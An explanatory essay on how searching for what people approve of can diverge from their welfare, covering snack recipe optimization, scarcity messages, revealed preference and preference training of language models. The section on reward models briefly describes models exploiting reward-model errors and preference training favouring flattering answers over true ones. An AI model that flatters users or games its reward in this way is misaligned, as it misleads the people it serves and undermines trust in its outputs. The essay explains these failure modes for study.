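# What Hyperpalatable Food and Engineered Scarcity Cues Show About Optimizing Against Human Judgment

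## What does it mean to optimize against human judgment?

Optimizing against human judgment means searching many options for the ones people approve of most, and continuing until the search finds options that people approve of but that don't benefit them, or that harm them. This can happen when food companies and online shops search for what sells, and when AI developers adjust language models towards the answers people prefer. The subject draws on nutrition science, marketing research, welfare economics and machine learning. A question common to all four is how much a person's choice reveals about whether the thing they chose was good for them.

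Suppose a company wants a new cheese puff. Its food scientists make forty versions that differ in salt, fat, sugar and crunch, and tasters pick the ones they like. The scientists then make forty variations on the winners and repeat the test. The puff that reaches the shops is the result of many rounds of people's choices. Now suppose an online shoe shop shows half its visitors the usual page and the other half a page with the words "2 left" beside the price. More people buy from the page with the message, so the shop keeps it, without anyone having to check how many shoes are in the warehouse.

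Both cases have the same parts. A *judgment* is a person's evaluation of an option, such as a rating, a choice or continued use. *Welfare* is how well a person's life or interests actually go, as distinct from what the person chooses or approves of at the moment. A *cue* is a perceptible feature from which people infer value, such as the sweetness of a snack or the words "2 left". A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, as when a company that wants satisfied customers counts tasters' picks. *Search* means generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on the proxy. A wider search tries more candidates or more varied ones.

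### Cues and the options around them

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked at Berkeley in the 1940s, argued that perceptible features are only probabilistic indicators of the things people need to know about. In *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, Hoffrage and Hertwig illustrate his idea with a quiz question about which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person who doesn't know can use a cue, such as whether a city has a major airport. The cue's validity is the percentage of correct answers it makes possible. Among the fifty largest American cities, the airport cue has a validity of 60%.

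A cue's validity depends on both the cue and the list of cities. Having an intercity railway station had a validity of 77% among German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, but 0% when the list was shortened to those with more than 300,000, even though the stations were the same.

People don't reliably notice such a change. Hoffrage and Hertwig describe an experiment in which Austrian students compared American cities. Students who saw a random sample of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants got 72.3% right and put their confidence at 70.7%, so they were very well calibrated. Students who saw only cities above 400,000 got 61.5% right, but their confidence was higher, at 73.6%. Each of these groups had only ten students, but two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern.

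It also matters how someone picks the options. In an earlier study with German cities, people who answered randomly drawn questions were right 71.7% of the time and 70.8% confident. On questions that were not randomly drawn, they were right 52.9% of the time and still 66.7% confident. The researchers' explanation was that quiz writers tend to favour questions on which the usual cues suggest the wrong answer. A later review found that overconfidence averaged 9% across 95 data sets with selected questions and 1% across 35 with representative ones, and that the difficulty of the questions did not account for the difference.

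### Three ways for a judgment to fail

Some judgments are poor even though no one has optimized against them. A person who picks lottery numbers by family birthdays, for example, uses a cue that never carried any information about the draw.

Other judgments fail because the environment changed. A traveller may have learned that clear water is safe to drink, which was true at home, and then fall ill in a place where clear water carries germs. The traveller's rule failed there even though nobody had selected the water on offer for looking clean.

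Some judgments fail because someone selected the options for their ability to pass them. The cheese puff is on the shelf because it won tastings, and the "2 left" message is on the page because it raised sales. Selecting options this way can sacrifice anything the judgment overlooks. Optimization against human judgment produces this failure even when no one intends to deceive. The food scientists may be eager to please, and the shop's staff may never have wondered why the message works.

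In principle, one can distinguish these failures by asking people to judge options that nobody has selected. If people judge these ordinary options badly even in familiar surroundings, their judgment was already poor. If they judge them well in familiar surroundings but badly in new ones, the change in environment caused the failure. If they judge them well in today's surroundings but misjudge the options that a search has selected, the search caused it. Real cases are often mixtures, and a modern supermarket is probably one.

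The distinction matters for what one does next. A traveller can learn a new rule about water, and the water will not adapt. If shoppers learn to ignore "2 left", a shop that keeps testing messages will look for whatever works on shoppers who ignore "2 left". (Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a general statement of the problem.)

### Is what people choose simply good for them?

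All of this assumes that what people choose can differ from what is good for them. A long tradition in economics, known as revealed preference, infers people's welfare from their choices. The economist Bernheim set out its premises in 2016: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern our judgments, and when we choose, we seek to benefit ourselves. If these premises hold, the puff that wins the tastings is the better puff.

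The view is worth taking seriously because it replaces a question that looks like pure opinion (is she better off with the salad or the sandwich?) with one that has an answer (which would she choose?). It also gives weight to people's access to their own experience, which outsiders can only guess at.

The most useful reply comes from Bernheim himself, who wants to keep choice at the centre of welfare economics. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. In his example, a woman chooses between two closed boxes, a red one holding apples and a yellow one holding pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, but she would have taken the red one if she had looked inside. Her taste in fruit is sound, but her choice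 of box isn't good evidence of it because she was wrong about what the yellow box held.

A shoe buyer who hurries because of a false "2 left" is in the same position as the person who takes the yellow box, and even a strict believer in deferring to people's choices has no reason to defer to that one. The cheese puff is a harder case because the taster knows exactly what the puff tastes like, but may not know how many she will eat once the bag is open, or what years of eating them will do to her. If she does know and still wants the puffs, then on Bernheim's account a nutritionist who disapproves just has a different idea of a good life. That seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from people eating a lot of something unhealthy.

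Another reply is that people's choices conflict with one another. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) ran a grocery delivery programme for 389 customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. Customers chose a basket from a list of twenty foods a week ahead. On delivery, they got a surprise offer to swap up to four items, and 46% swapped at least one. The new baskets held fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. In later weeks customers could rule out swaps in advance, and 53% did. Oddly, those who had swapped before were less likely to rule them out (44%) than those who hadn't (60%).

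Whether swapping made people better off depends on which of their preferences are used to judge it. For the typical swapper, it lowered the basket's value by about 5% according to the preferences they showed a week ahead, but raised it by about as much according to their preferences at the door. Sadoff and colleagues tried to decide between the two with a measure based only on foods that people never swapped in or out, and by that measure half of the swappers were worse off. *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (2024), a field experiment with 3,666 lunch choices in a college canteen, found no inconsistency between advance and immediate preferences at the level of whole meals.

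*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a well-meaning provider ignores such conflicts. A party guest empties a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The model gives each user of an online platform two selves. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability *q*, and the impulsive self takes the next item with probability *p*, whatever the deliberate self wants. On average, the user wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and consumes another *p*/(1 − *p*) after having had enough. With *q* at 0.9, the user wants ten items. If the platform shifts to content that raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing *q*, and the user still thinks a visit worthwhile, the average session grows from eleven items to nineteen.

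Kleinberg and colleagues add that it would stretch the comparison to imagine a host who could engineer chips precisely enough to maximize how many the guests eat, but that a platform choosing from a vast supply of content comes close to having this ability. A snack company comes even closer to having it.

People's use of a product can also fail to show that it benefits them even when they have judged it correctly. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked American college students to put prices on four weeks without TikTok, with real money at stake. Users wanted $55 on average to quit alone, but would have paid $24 to have everyone taking part on their campus quit, themselves included. An economist who looked only at the $55 would have concluded that TikTok greatly benefited these students. Users who wished the platforms gone usually stayed because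 they feared missing out on what others were doing.

Revealed preference still holds, but only as a presumption. A choice is decent evidence of welfare when the person understands the options and would choose the same way next week. But search keeps whatever people choose, whether they choose it for good reasons or bad ones.

### Measuring welfare by other means

If the search optimizes for people's choices, an independent check has to use some other measure. For food, the obvious candidates are body weight and health. Both are physical facts that can be assessed without relying on the eater's judgment. But weight has many causes and changes slowly, and a person may knowingly accept some extra weight for the pleasure of eating.

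For shopping, one can count returned goods. A return is a second judgment, which the buyer makes after trying on the shoes and after the countdown has ended. But returning something takes effort, so many disappointed buyers keep what they bought, and some buyers return things for reasons unrelated to the sales page, such as a bad fit.

Regret is more direct, since researchers can ask people about it. Bernheim is sceptical of answers to such questions. In pilot surveys he ran with a colleague, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, although ratings that low were common when people described the past. He also cites patients with colostomies, who report being about as happy as anyone else, yet are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation. People seem to reset the scale to whatever has become normal for them. He thinks the answers have some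 value, but that researchers can't take them at face value.

Information, including an AI model's answers, can be measured by its accuracy. Accuracy is the clearest of these measures when someone can check the facts. But an accurate answer may be useless to the person who asked, and many requests have no correct answer.

These are all imperfect measures of welfare, but they go wrong for different reasons. So if sales rise while health, returns and regret all get worse, it is hard to argue that buyers are better off.

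### How developers train models on preferences

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large model at this stage is given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies the name, then rambles on through loosely related web text. Developers next train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant. After that, *preference training* adjusts the model towards outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher.

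Optimizing against human judgment begins with people comparing two answers to the same request and picking the better one. Developers ask for comparisons instead of scores because scores are inconsistent from one person to the next, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

Human picks are slow and expensive, so developers use them to train a *reward model*, usually another language model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the picks:

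probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these percentages fit people's recorded choices as well as possible.

Developers can then use the reward model in more than one way. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating the cycle many times. *Best-of-N* draws N answers to a request and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Rejection sampling is a hybrid in which developers draw perhaps ten to thirty answers per request, keep the top scorers, and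 train the model on those. Direct preference optimization instead trains on the comparisons themselves and, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes, avoids fitting a separate reward model.

The food scientists would recognize most of this. It is a search that keeps what scores well. The main addition is a *divergence budget*, a limit on how far training may move the model from its starting behaviour. The reason for it, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained on the learned reward alone "may exploit reward-model errors". In practice the limit usually takes the form of a price, and training maximizes

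average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence is the average, over the model's present answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer is now than it was at the start. If a model drops half of its former answers, by probability, and doubles the chance of each of the rest, it has moved by log 2, or about 0.69. β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement. A high β keeps the model close to where it began, while a low β lets it move far for a small gain in reward. One can measure the same distance for best-of-N, even though that method doesn't change the model itself.

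Preference training is now only one of the methods developers use to finish training a model. Lambert lists it beside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Preference training matters most when answers can't be checked. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither can be marked wrong, so a developer can only ask which one people like better.

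Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the weakness of such training as a gap between the proxy reward and the true objective. That gap has two parts, one between the reward model and human judgment, and another between human judgment and welfare. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on human values in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want). They found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute, a habit they trace to revealed preference theory. *Positive Alignment* (2026) gives examples of what this substitution can miss, such as when users prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. More comparisons, and more careful ones, can bring the reward model closer to what people would pick, but even a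 model that predicted every pick perfectly would score the flattering answer higher whenever people preferred it.

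## Was taste once a reliable guide to food?

Food companies can only have broken the link between taste and nourishment if that link once existed. The usual story is that early humans liked sweet, salty and fatty foods because those foods kept them alive, and that the liking has outlasted the conditions that made it useful. Good evidence supports parts of this story, but other parts are guesses about the past that people repeat as fact.

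### What the tastes indicated

A few tastes correspond directly to something in the food. *How Micronutrient Status May Affect Eating Behavior* (Alanazi, Allen and colleagues, 2026) lists sugar, sodium and glutamate as having their own taste receptors, and calcium as possibly having one. In unprocessed food, sweetness came mainly from fruit, honey and milk, and it indicated sugar, a source of ready energy. Saltiness indicated sodium, which the body needs and most plants contain little of. Savouriness comes from free glutamate, which is a rough sign of protein, since ripe tomatoes are full of glutamate but have hardly any protein. Bitterness was a warning because many plant poisons are bitter, but so are plenty of nourishing leaves. Someone who refused everything bitter would rarely have eaten poison but would have missed some good food.

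Most vitamins and minerals have no known taste receptor. *Micronutrients and food choice* (Brunstrom and Schatzker, 2022) cites a review of fruits, tubers, meats and grains that found no association between how sweet a food was and how rich it was in vitamins and minerals. Bland foods were often richer in them than sweet fruit. If appetite ever tracked these nutrients, it must have relied on more than taste.

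### How eating could follow need

One candidate is flavour-nutrient learning, in which a distinctive flavour becomes more appealing after digestion of the food delivers energy or a nutrient the body was short of. Animals can learn this way. Sheep that lack vitamin E, for example, come to prefer feed that contains more of it. Results in people have been inconsistent even for energy, and the psychologist Yeomans subtitled a 2012 review of them "An elusive phenomenon?". Brunstrom and Schatzker suggest that the learning may be too slow for short laboratory studies to detect. That could be right, but the results could also be inconsistent because people learn little in this way.

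Sensory-specific satiety is easier to observe. A food becomes less appealing as someone eats it, while other foods keep their appeal, so a person who can't face any more roast chicken still has room for pudding. This spreads eating over several foods without the eater having to detect the nutrients in them. Rolls and colleagues, who described the effect in 1981, took it to be an inbuilt way of ensuring a varied diet. But as some of the same researchers reported that year in *Variety in a meal enhances food intake in man*, people also eat more when there is more to choose from. This can happen even when the variety is almost entirely in taste rather than nutrients, as with ten flavours of crisps.

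A person might also make up for a large lunch with a small dinner. In *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake* (1991), Birch, Johnson and colleagues measured what 15 children aged two to five ate on six days. A child's calories at a given meal varied by 33.6% on average (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), but the daily total varied by only 10.4%, and a small meal usually followed a big one. The researchers concluded that children adjust each meal to the one before.

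Hanley and Hutcheon (2010) replied that a total always varies relatively less than its parts, because high and low values partly cancel. When they simulated children whose meals were unrelated to one another, the daily totals still varied much less than the meals. If six unrelated meals of equal average size each vary by 33.6%, their total varies by 33.6/√6, or about 14%. Chance alone would also usually make the meal after an unusually large one smaller, which leaves little for compensation to explain.

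The evidence is better over months. Appetite rises in pregnancy or with very heavy physical activity, and typically falls again afterwards. People may also respond to energy density (calories per gram). University of Bristol's *Nutritional Intelligence*, a summary of one group's research, describes British diet records in which calories per meal rose with energy density up to a point and then fell, so people must have taken smaller portions of the most energy-dense meals. The researchers answered a published challenge to this finding in *Reply to Robinson et al* (2023).

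People seem to have a separate appetite for protein. Alanazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which putting women on low-protein or high-protein diets changed how much protein they later ate and how much they liked savoury flavours. Such an appetite could itself cause overeating. Suppose a man eats until he has had 75 grams of protein, which supplies about 300 calories. If protein makes up 15% of the calories in his food, he stops at 2,000 calories. If added sugar and oil dilute it to 12%, he stops at 2,500. Nutrition researchers call this effect protein leverage, though real appetites are surely less strict than in this example.

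The best evidence that humans have an appetite for a particular mineral comes from sodium. People with Addison's disease, whose bodies lose too much sodium, eat more salt and become more sensitive to its taste.

### Clara Davis's infants

The most famous test of whether people can feed themselves by appetite began in 1926, when the paediatrician Clara Davis took charge of a few newly weaned infants in a Cleveland hospital. She later moved the project to Chicago, and 15 children eventually took part. They were six to eleven months old at the start and had never eaten solid food, so nobody had yet taught them what to like. At each meal a nurse set out about ten dishes from a list of 34 foods, which included bone marrow, beef, peas, carrots, fruit and milk. The Last Word on Nothing's *Here’s What Happened When a Doctor Fed Infants Whatever They Wanted* (2016) quotes the nurses' orders to sit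 still with a spoon until the child reached for or pointed to a dish, and to show no reaction to the choice. Over six years, Davis recorded about 36,000 meals.

No two children ate alike. One breakfast was a pint of orange juice and some liver, and a boy called Donald ate nearly two pounds of oranges in a day. Yet Wilson reports in *Are We Born Craving a Balanced Diet?* that all the children were healthy within a few months, though four had arrived seriously underweight and five had rickets. On average they took 17% of their calories from protein, 35% from fat and 48% from carbohydrate, much as nutritionists would advise now. Story and Brown (1987) recalculated the diets of three of the infants in *Do young children instinctively know what to eat?* and found intakes well above the 1980 American recommended allowances, with the possible exception of iron.

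The story of Davis's first child is weak evidence for the wisdom of the body, though people who believe in the idea like to tell it. The boy had severe rickets, and Davis put cod liver oil, a source of vitamin D, among his dishes. He took it on and off until his bones had healed and then never touched it again. But the other four children with rickets recovered without the oil, so he may not have needed it, and a small boy could easily go off cod liver oil for other reasons.

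Davis told her colleagues in 1939 that the "trick" in the experiment was the food list. Every food on it was unprocessed and nutritious, and she had left out sugar and white flour, both staples of the time. The sweetest foods on offer were milk and fruit, the children's two favourites, so the children could satisfy a taste for sweetness only with nutritious food. Davis selected the options, as a food company does, but she chose them for the children's health rather than for appeal.

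The study also lacked a comparison. An infant who pointed at bowls at random would probably have thrived on those 34 foods too, so the results don't show whether appetite guided the children to a good diet. They do show that no child ate only meat, fish and eggs, which would have risked scurvy, but getting tired of one food and moving on to the next would have been enough to prevent that. Her records might have shown more, but someone threw them out after she died in 1959, and her 1939 paper contains no tables.

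She had hoped to offer another group of infants natural and processed foods side by side, but the Depression ended her funding. Sclafani and Springer ran a similar experiment on rats in 1976. *Development of food choice during infancy* recounts that rats with unlimited laboratory chow regulated their weight satisfactorily, but those also given tasty supermarket foods became massively obese.

*Adolescent-Selected Food Intake and Engagement with the External Food Environment* is an observational study of 911 adolescents in Accra, Ghana. Those who chose more of their own food had less healthy diets, with more sugar, less protein and fibre, and less of six of the eleven vitamins and minerals that the researchers measured. They may also have differed in other ways, such as having more money to spend or eating away from home more often.

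### The search for nutritional wisdom in adults

No one has repeated Davis's study, and no ethics committee would now allow it. Brunstrom, a psychologist, and Schatzker, a food journalist, looked for nutritional wisdom (an ability to choose foods by their vitamins and minerals) without depriving anyone. In their first experiment, 45 adults chose 210 times between two pairs of fruits or vegetables, shown in photographs. The researchers scored each pair for complementarity, which is high when one food supplies what the other lacks. People tended to prefer the higher-scoring pairs, even after the researchers accounted for energy density and left out pairs made of the same food twice.

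A second experiment, with 83 people and different foods, also controlled for how much people liked each food and how rich in vitamins they thought it was. People still preferred complementary pairs. In the first experiment, people had also preferred pairs with more vitamins and minerals in total. In the second, that preference didn't hold across all the trials, but it did among pairs of two different foods.

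The two researchers then examined two-part meals, such as steak and chips, in British diet diaries. When they shuffled the parts at random, complementarity fell by about 3%. Shuffling also produced an average of 236 meals with a large excess of some nutrient, compared with 105 in the real diaries.

These effects are small, and some of them have more ordinary explanations. In the first experiment, a portion of carrot supplied 276% of a day's vitamin A and none of the other five foods supplied more than 9%, so a pair's score depended heavily on whether it contained one helping of carrot. People who simply liked carrot with something else would have seemed to be choosing for nutrition. The second experiment is less open to this objection because it accounted for liking, but liking predicted people's choices far better than complementarity did. Shuffling the diaries produces meals that no cook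 would serve. Brunstrom and Schatzker also allow that a cuisine could pass good combinations down the generations, so people might eat well without sensing anything about vitamins.

In January 2026, Brunstrom and other colleagues extended the idea to ultra-processed food. The term comes from Nova, which classifies foods by processing rather than nutrients, and it refers to industrially formulated food. They re-analysed a feeding trial in which 20 people ate more food by weight, but fewer calories, on an unprocessed diet than on an ultra-processed one. They argued that people on the unprocessed diet had to eat a lot of vegetables and fruit to get their vitamins and minerals, whereas many ultra-processed foods supply these along with plenty of calories.

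The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study reanalysing UPF clinical trial* collected comments from four scientists. Martin Warren found the framework compelling but said its assumptions about the ideal balance of nutrients were untested. Tom Sanders objected that the trial was not designed to answer this question. Jules Griffin pointed out that fibre could explain why the unprocessed meals were healthier. Fibre seems the simpler explanation, because it fills people up whether or not they can sense vitamins.

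### Separating a taste from its nutrient

Appetite can only respond to the flavours it gets. Refining keeps the sugar and discards much of what came with it. The sweetness of table sugar still correctly indicates energy, but not the vitamin C, fibre and water that an orange would have provided. Refining also concentrates the calories. Temneanu, Bozomitu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* that energy-dense snacks and sweets often contain more than 400 calories per 100 grams, compared with roughly 60 to 80 for most vegetables and fruit.

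Low-calorie sweeteners break the link between sweetness and energy. How well sweetness predicts sugar content also depends on which foods are available, just as how well Hoffrage and Hertwig's railway stations predicted a city's size depended on which cities were on the list. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* (Valicente, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which the correlation between a food's sweetness and its sugar content was 0.72 among unprocessed foods and 0.42 among ultra-processed ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in sugar content associated with sweetness, about half for unprocessed foods and less than a fifth for ultra-processed ones.

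Added flavours also interfere with flavour-nutrient learning. *Added flavors*, a review of whether flavourings contribute to weight gain, uses strawberries as an example. The flavour of fresh strawberries always comes with the same nutrients, so people can learn to expect those nutrients from it. If they also taste it in sweets, yoghurts and milkshakes, it no longer predicts any particular nutrients. Brunstrom and Schatzker add that tomato plants make the aromas people like from essential nutrients, so a tomato's aroma is a clue to its nutritional value. A manufacturer can add such an aroma to a potato chip, giving it what NIHR Bristol Biomedical Research Centre's *New research shows humans possess surprising nutritional intelligence* calls a false "sheen" of nutrition.

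A 1933 experiment shows that a mismatch between flavour and nutrition can harm rats. Harris and colleagues studied whether rats short of vitamin B could pick out the food that contained it. When the researchers offered too many foods at once, or kept changing which flavour went with the vitamin, the rats became deficient even though adequate food was available.

Low-calorie sweeteners ought to cause a similar mismatch for calories rather than a vitamin, since a person who drinks both ordinary and diet cola gets much the same sweetness, sometimes with 140 calories and sometimes with none. But it isn't clear that this makes anyone overeat. Valicente and colleagues judge that most of the evidence suggests these sweeteners help people control their weight. And if people are poor at learning which flavours bring energy, as the inconsistent human studies suggest, sweeteners have little learning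 to disrupt.

### How strong is the premise?

There is good evidence that people can taste sugar, sodium and glutamate, and that a shortage of sodium, protein or (over months) energy raises the appetite for it. For vitamins and most minerals, the human evidence is thin. In 2000 the American Institute of Medicine treated people's intake of these nutrients as independent of their need. Alanazi and colleagues, who include Brunstrom and Schatzker, think this was a mistake, but apart from work on sodium, they know of no quantitative human experiment on the question since before the Second World War. British sailors got scurvy, and poor farmers in the American South got pellagra from a lack of niacin, but it is hard to tell whether their appetites failed to guide them to the right food or they couldn't get it.

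The evolutionary part is conjecture, and more plausible for some tastes than for others. The body's need for sugar and salt seems the best explanation for why people like them. Sensory-specific satiety may have evolved to balance the diet, but it may just as easily be ordinary habituation, like getting used to smells and background noise. There are no measurements of how well prehistoric people did by eating what they liked. Valicente and colleagues point out that appetite was an imperfect guide even before modern processing, since obesity is thousands of years old and Western records of it go back more than 300 years. Farm animals will also eat unhealthy amounts of concentrated feed if they get the chance.

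But the case against recipe search requires only that, among the foods people once had, liking a food was some evidence that it was worth eating. That is probably true, mostly because of which foods were available rather than because the body could sense what it needed. Davis's infants could safely follow a taste for sweetness when the sweetest foods offered were milk and fruit, but there is no reason to think that taste would have protected them from a bowl of sugar.

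## How do food companies search for products that sell?

Food companies pick recipes that will sell, whereas Clara Davis picked her 34 foods to keep children healthy. In the 1970s, some companies began using a formal method to find these recipes. *Introduction: Systematics* (Moskowitz, 2019) is a first-hand account by Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who began in a US Army food laboratory and later advised Campbell Soup, Kraft and PepsiCo.

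Developers first make a set of prototypes, from six to 45 or more, that vary several ingredients at once according to a statistical plan. Consumers then taste and rate them. In a large study, about 300 people might each try five to eight. A statistician fits an equation that predicts liking from the quantities of the ingredients, and looks for the recipe with the highest predicted liking. Statisticians call the equation a response surface because, with two ingredients, it can be graphed as a surface whose height is the predicted liking. The company makes the recipe at the highest point, which may not have been among the prototypes, and tries it on the market.

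Moskowitz recalls that developers resisted making prototypes they knew would taste bad. But the method needs them, because comparing equally good recipes doesn't show which changes would improve a recipe. The equation works much like a reward model, since it lets the company score recipes that nobody has tasted.

### The bliss point

Liking usually rises with sweetness up to some level and then falls. The *bliss point* is the sweetness at which it peaks. A real example comes from food scientists who were developing a green tea cookie with erythritol, a sugar substitute. In *Sensory-Driven Formulation Optimization, Physicochemical Properties, Antioxidant Activity, and Structural Characterization*, they varied the tea powder, the sweetener and the butter, each at a low, middle or high level, which they coded as −1, 0 and 1. With tea and butter at their middle levels, their fitted equation for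 the tasters' score comes down to

score = 80.12 − 1.20*B* − 7.29*B*²

where *B* is the level of sweetener. The low level scores 74.0, the middle 80.1 and the high 71.6. The peak is at *B* = −1.20/(2 × 7.29), or about −0.08, so the best cookie is very slightly less sweet than the middle one.

The full equation also shows why developers vary the ingredients together. With the most butter, the best sweetener level falls to −0.23, and with the least butter it rises to 0.07. A developer who chose the sweetener level before the butter level could miss the best combination.

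The curve is almost flat near its top. Cutting the sweetener to −0.4, well on the way to the low level, still gives a score of 79.4, less than a point below the peak. A similarly flat peak was worth a lot of money to Cadbury Schweppes, which owned Dr Pepper in 2004 and asked Moskowitz for a cherry-vanilla version of the drink. According to Moss (2013), in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*, Moskowitz's firm tested 61 formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, in 3,904 tastings, with tasters resting for five minutes between sips. Their ratings peaked over a range of syrup levels rather than at one, so Cadbury could use 1.69 millilitres of syrup instead of 2 without making the drink less appealing. Cadbury wanted to save on syrup, and any benefit to drinkers was incidental.

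A single average curve can mislead a company about its customers. Some people like sugar water more the sweeter it gets, while others prefer it weak, and averaging them produces a bliss point in the middle that may suit neither group. Moskowitz therefore sorted tasters by what they liked. His work for Campbell's Prego brand found that about a third of Americans wanted extra-chunky spaghetti sauce, which no supermarket sold at the time. Campbell made it and it sold very well. This is the search at its most useful, since it found something that people wanted and nobody had offered them. (Moss adds that half a cup of the brand's traditional sauce contained more than two teaspoons of sugar.)

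### What each stage measures

Before making a product, a company may test a written description of it and count the people who say they would probably or definitely buy it. In one of Moskowitz's studies, 312 people put prices on 48 descriptions of yogurt. Some responded to health claims and others to promises of pleasure.

Taste panels measure liking, usually after very little food. Nancy Holthuysen, a researcher at Wageningen, told FoodIngredientsFirst (*Sensory Research*) that in the standard laboratory test of airline meals, people rated a single bite. Tasters' reactions can also contradict what they say they want. Moskowitz had people describe their ideal product and worked out the recipe that matched their description, but they liked a different recipe better.

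A launch shows how many people buy a product for the first time, which depends on advertising and curiosity as well as taste. PepsiCo went through some 3,000 formulations before it launched Crystal Pepsi, a clear cola, in 1992. The drink took 1% of the American soft drink market in its first year, but enthusiasm soon faded, and PepsiCo withdrew it in 1994. Repeat purchases are a better sign that people enjoy a product in ordinary use, though they also depend on price, habit and what else the shop stocks.

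Liking only partly predicts how much people eat. In a 1957 study of American soldiers, ratings on a nine-point scale correlated with the amounts of food they took and ate at between 0.51 and 0.77. Squaring those correlations shows that liking accounted for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the variation. Moskowitz found part of the explanation for the rest at the Army laboratory, while investigating why soldiers threw away half-eaten rations. They liked turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of it. White bread never excited them, but they could eat a great deal of it without feeling satisfied. A panel that rated one bite of each would have favoured the tetrazzini, but a company that earned more when people ate more would have done better with the bread.

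### When the first sip is wrong

The best-known failure of taste tests is New Coke. Coca-Cola ran 190,000 blind tests before it replaced its original recipe with a sweeter one in April 1985, and 79 days later it announced the old recipe's return. *Sweet Sorrow*, an article in Slate, suggests that the tests misled the company because tasters take small sips, which favour a sweeter drink, whereas customers drink whole cans and bottles. That may be part of the reason. But the tests also didn't measure how people would feel about losing the old Coke, and much of the anger was about that loss, so we can't tell from this episode how much sip size mattered.

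Two small studies of tea are better evidence because no participants were attached to a brand. In *Influence of sweetness on the sensory-specific satiety and long-term acceptability of tea* (2007), researchers used a taste test to find the sweetness people liked best. One group then drank tea at that sweetness for six weeks, and another drank a less sweet version. People liked the less sweet tea more as they kept drinking it. A quick test of sensory-specific satiety didn't predict such changes, though the researchers had hoped it would.

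In *Long-term acceptability and choice of teas differing in sweetness*, Chung and Vickers (2007) let 28 tea drinkers choose among three types of tea, each offered at a low sweetness and at the sweetness that had seemed best. Over 20 sessions, people came to like the less sweet teas more and grew more tired of the sweeter ones, but they didn't choose the less sweet teas any more often.

The taste test had missed a change in what people enjoyed, and a company that counted choices would have missed it too. But the drinkers may have come to like the less sweet tea more than before without preferring it to the sweeter one, in which case they had no reason to switch. A 2019 review, *The Role of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Sensory Factors in Sweetness Perception*, notes that there are very few long-term studies of reduced sugar, so it is hard to know how often this happens with other foods.

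### Designing for continued eating

Companies work on more than flavour. Moss reports that Frito-Lay, the maker of Doritos and Cheetos, had nearly 500 chemists, psychologists and technicians at a research complex near Dallas, and spent up to $30 million a year studying qualities such as crunch, aroma and the feel of food in the mouth. Their equipment included a $40,000 machine that imitated a chewing mouth. The researchers found that people like a chip that snaps under about four pounds of pressure per square inch.

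All of this is compatible with just trying to make a better chip. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that companies design snacks so that people won't notice how much they have eaten. Much of that claim's fame comes from the phrase "vanishing caloric density", which the food scientist Steven Witherly used when Moss brought him snacks to try. Witherly suggested that a Cheeto melts so fast that the brain registers no calories, so the person keeps eating. But he was explaining a finished product, and his explanation doesn't show why Frito-Lay gave the puff that texture.

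Moss suggests that Coca-Cola and Doritos succeed because their flavours are complex and no single one stands out enough to trigger the brain's signal to stop. This fits what the soldiers did with white bread, but complexity alone can't be enough, because Frito-Lay's expensive failures of the 1980s included a cracker with cheese topping and a shell with various fillings.

Some statements by executives come closer to showing that companies wanted people to eat more. Frito-Lay's chief executive told investors in 2010 that chips with less salt would give ageing customers "permission to snack". Bob Drane, who invented Lunchables, a packaged children's lunch of crackers, processed meat and cheese, later told medical students that food marketers advertise to "lock in 'heavy users'". Moss, who interviewed more than 300 people with experience of the industry, concluded that companies consciously tried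 to get people hooked. The economist Jayson Lusk objected in *The (Not So) Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food* that the average weight of American women in their forties had fallen by 0.2 pounds in ten years. But a change that small shows at most that weights had levelled off, and it has no bearing on what the companies intended.

### Foods from tobacco-owned brands

Tobacco companies owned several leading American food companies between 1980 and 2001, and critics have long suspected that they applied their tobacco methods to food. The most systematic evidence concerns *hyperpalatable food*, which exceeds set thresholds for fat with sugar, fat with sodium, or carbohydrate with sodium. Tera Fazzino, the University of Kansas psychologist who developed the definition, says in the KU Life Span Institute's *Q & A with researcher Tera Fazzino* that a natural food such as an apple typically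 has just one main nutrient that makes it tasty.

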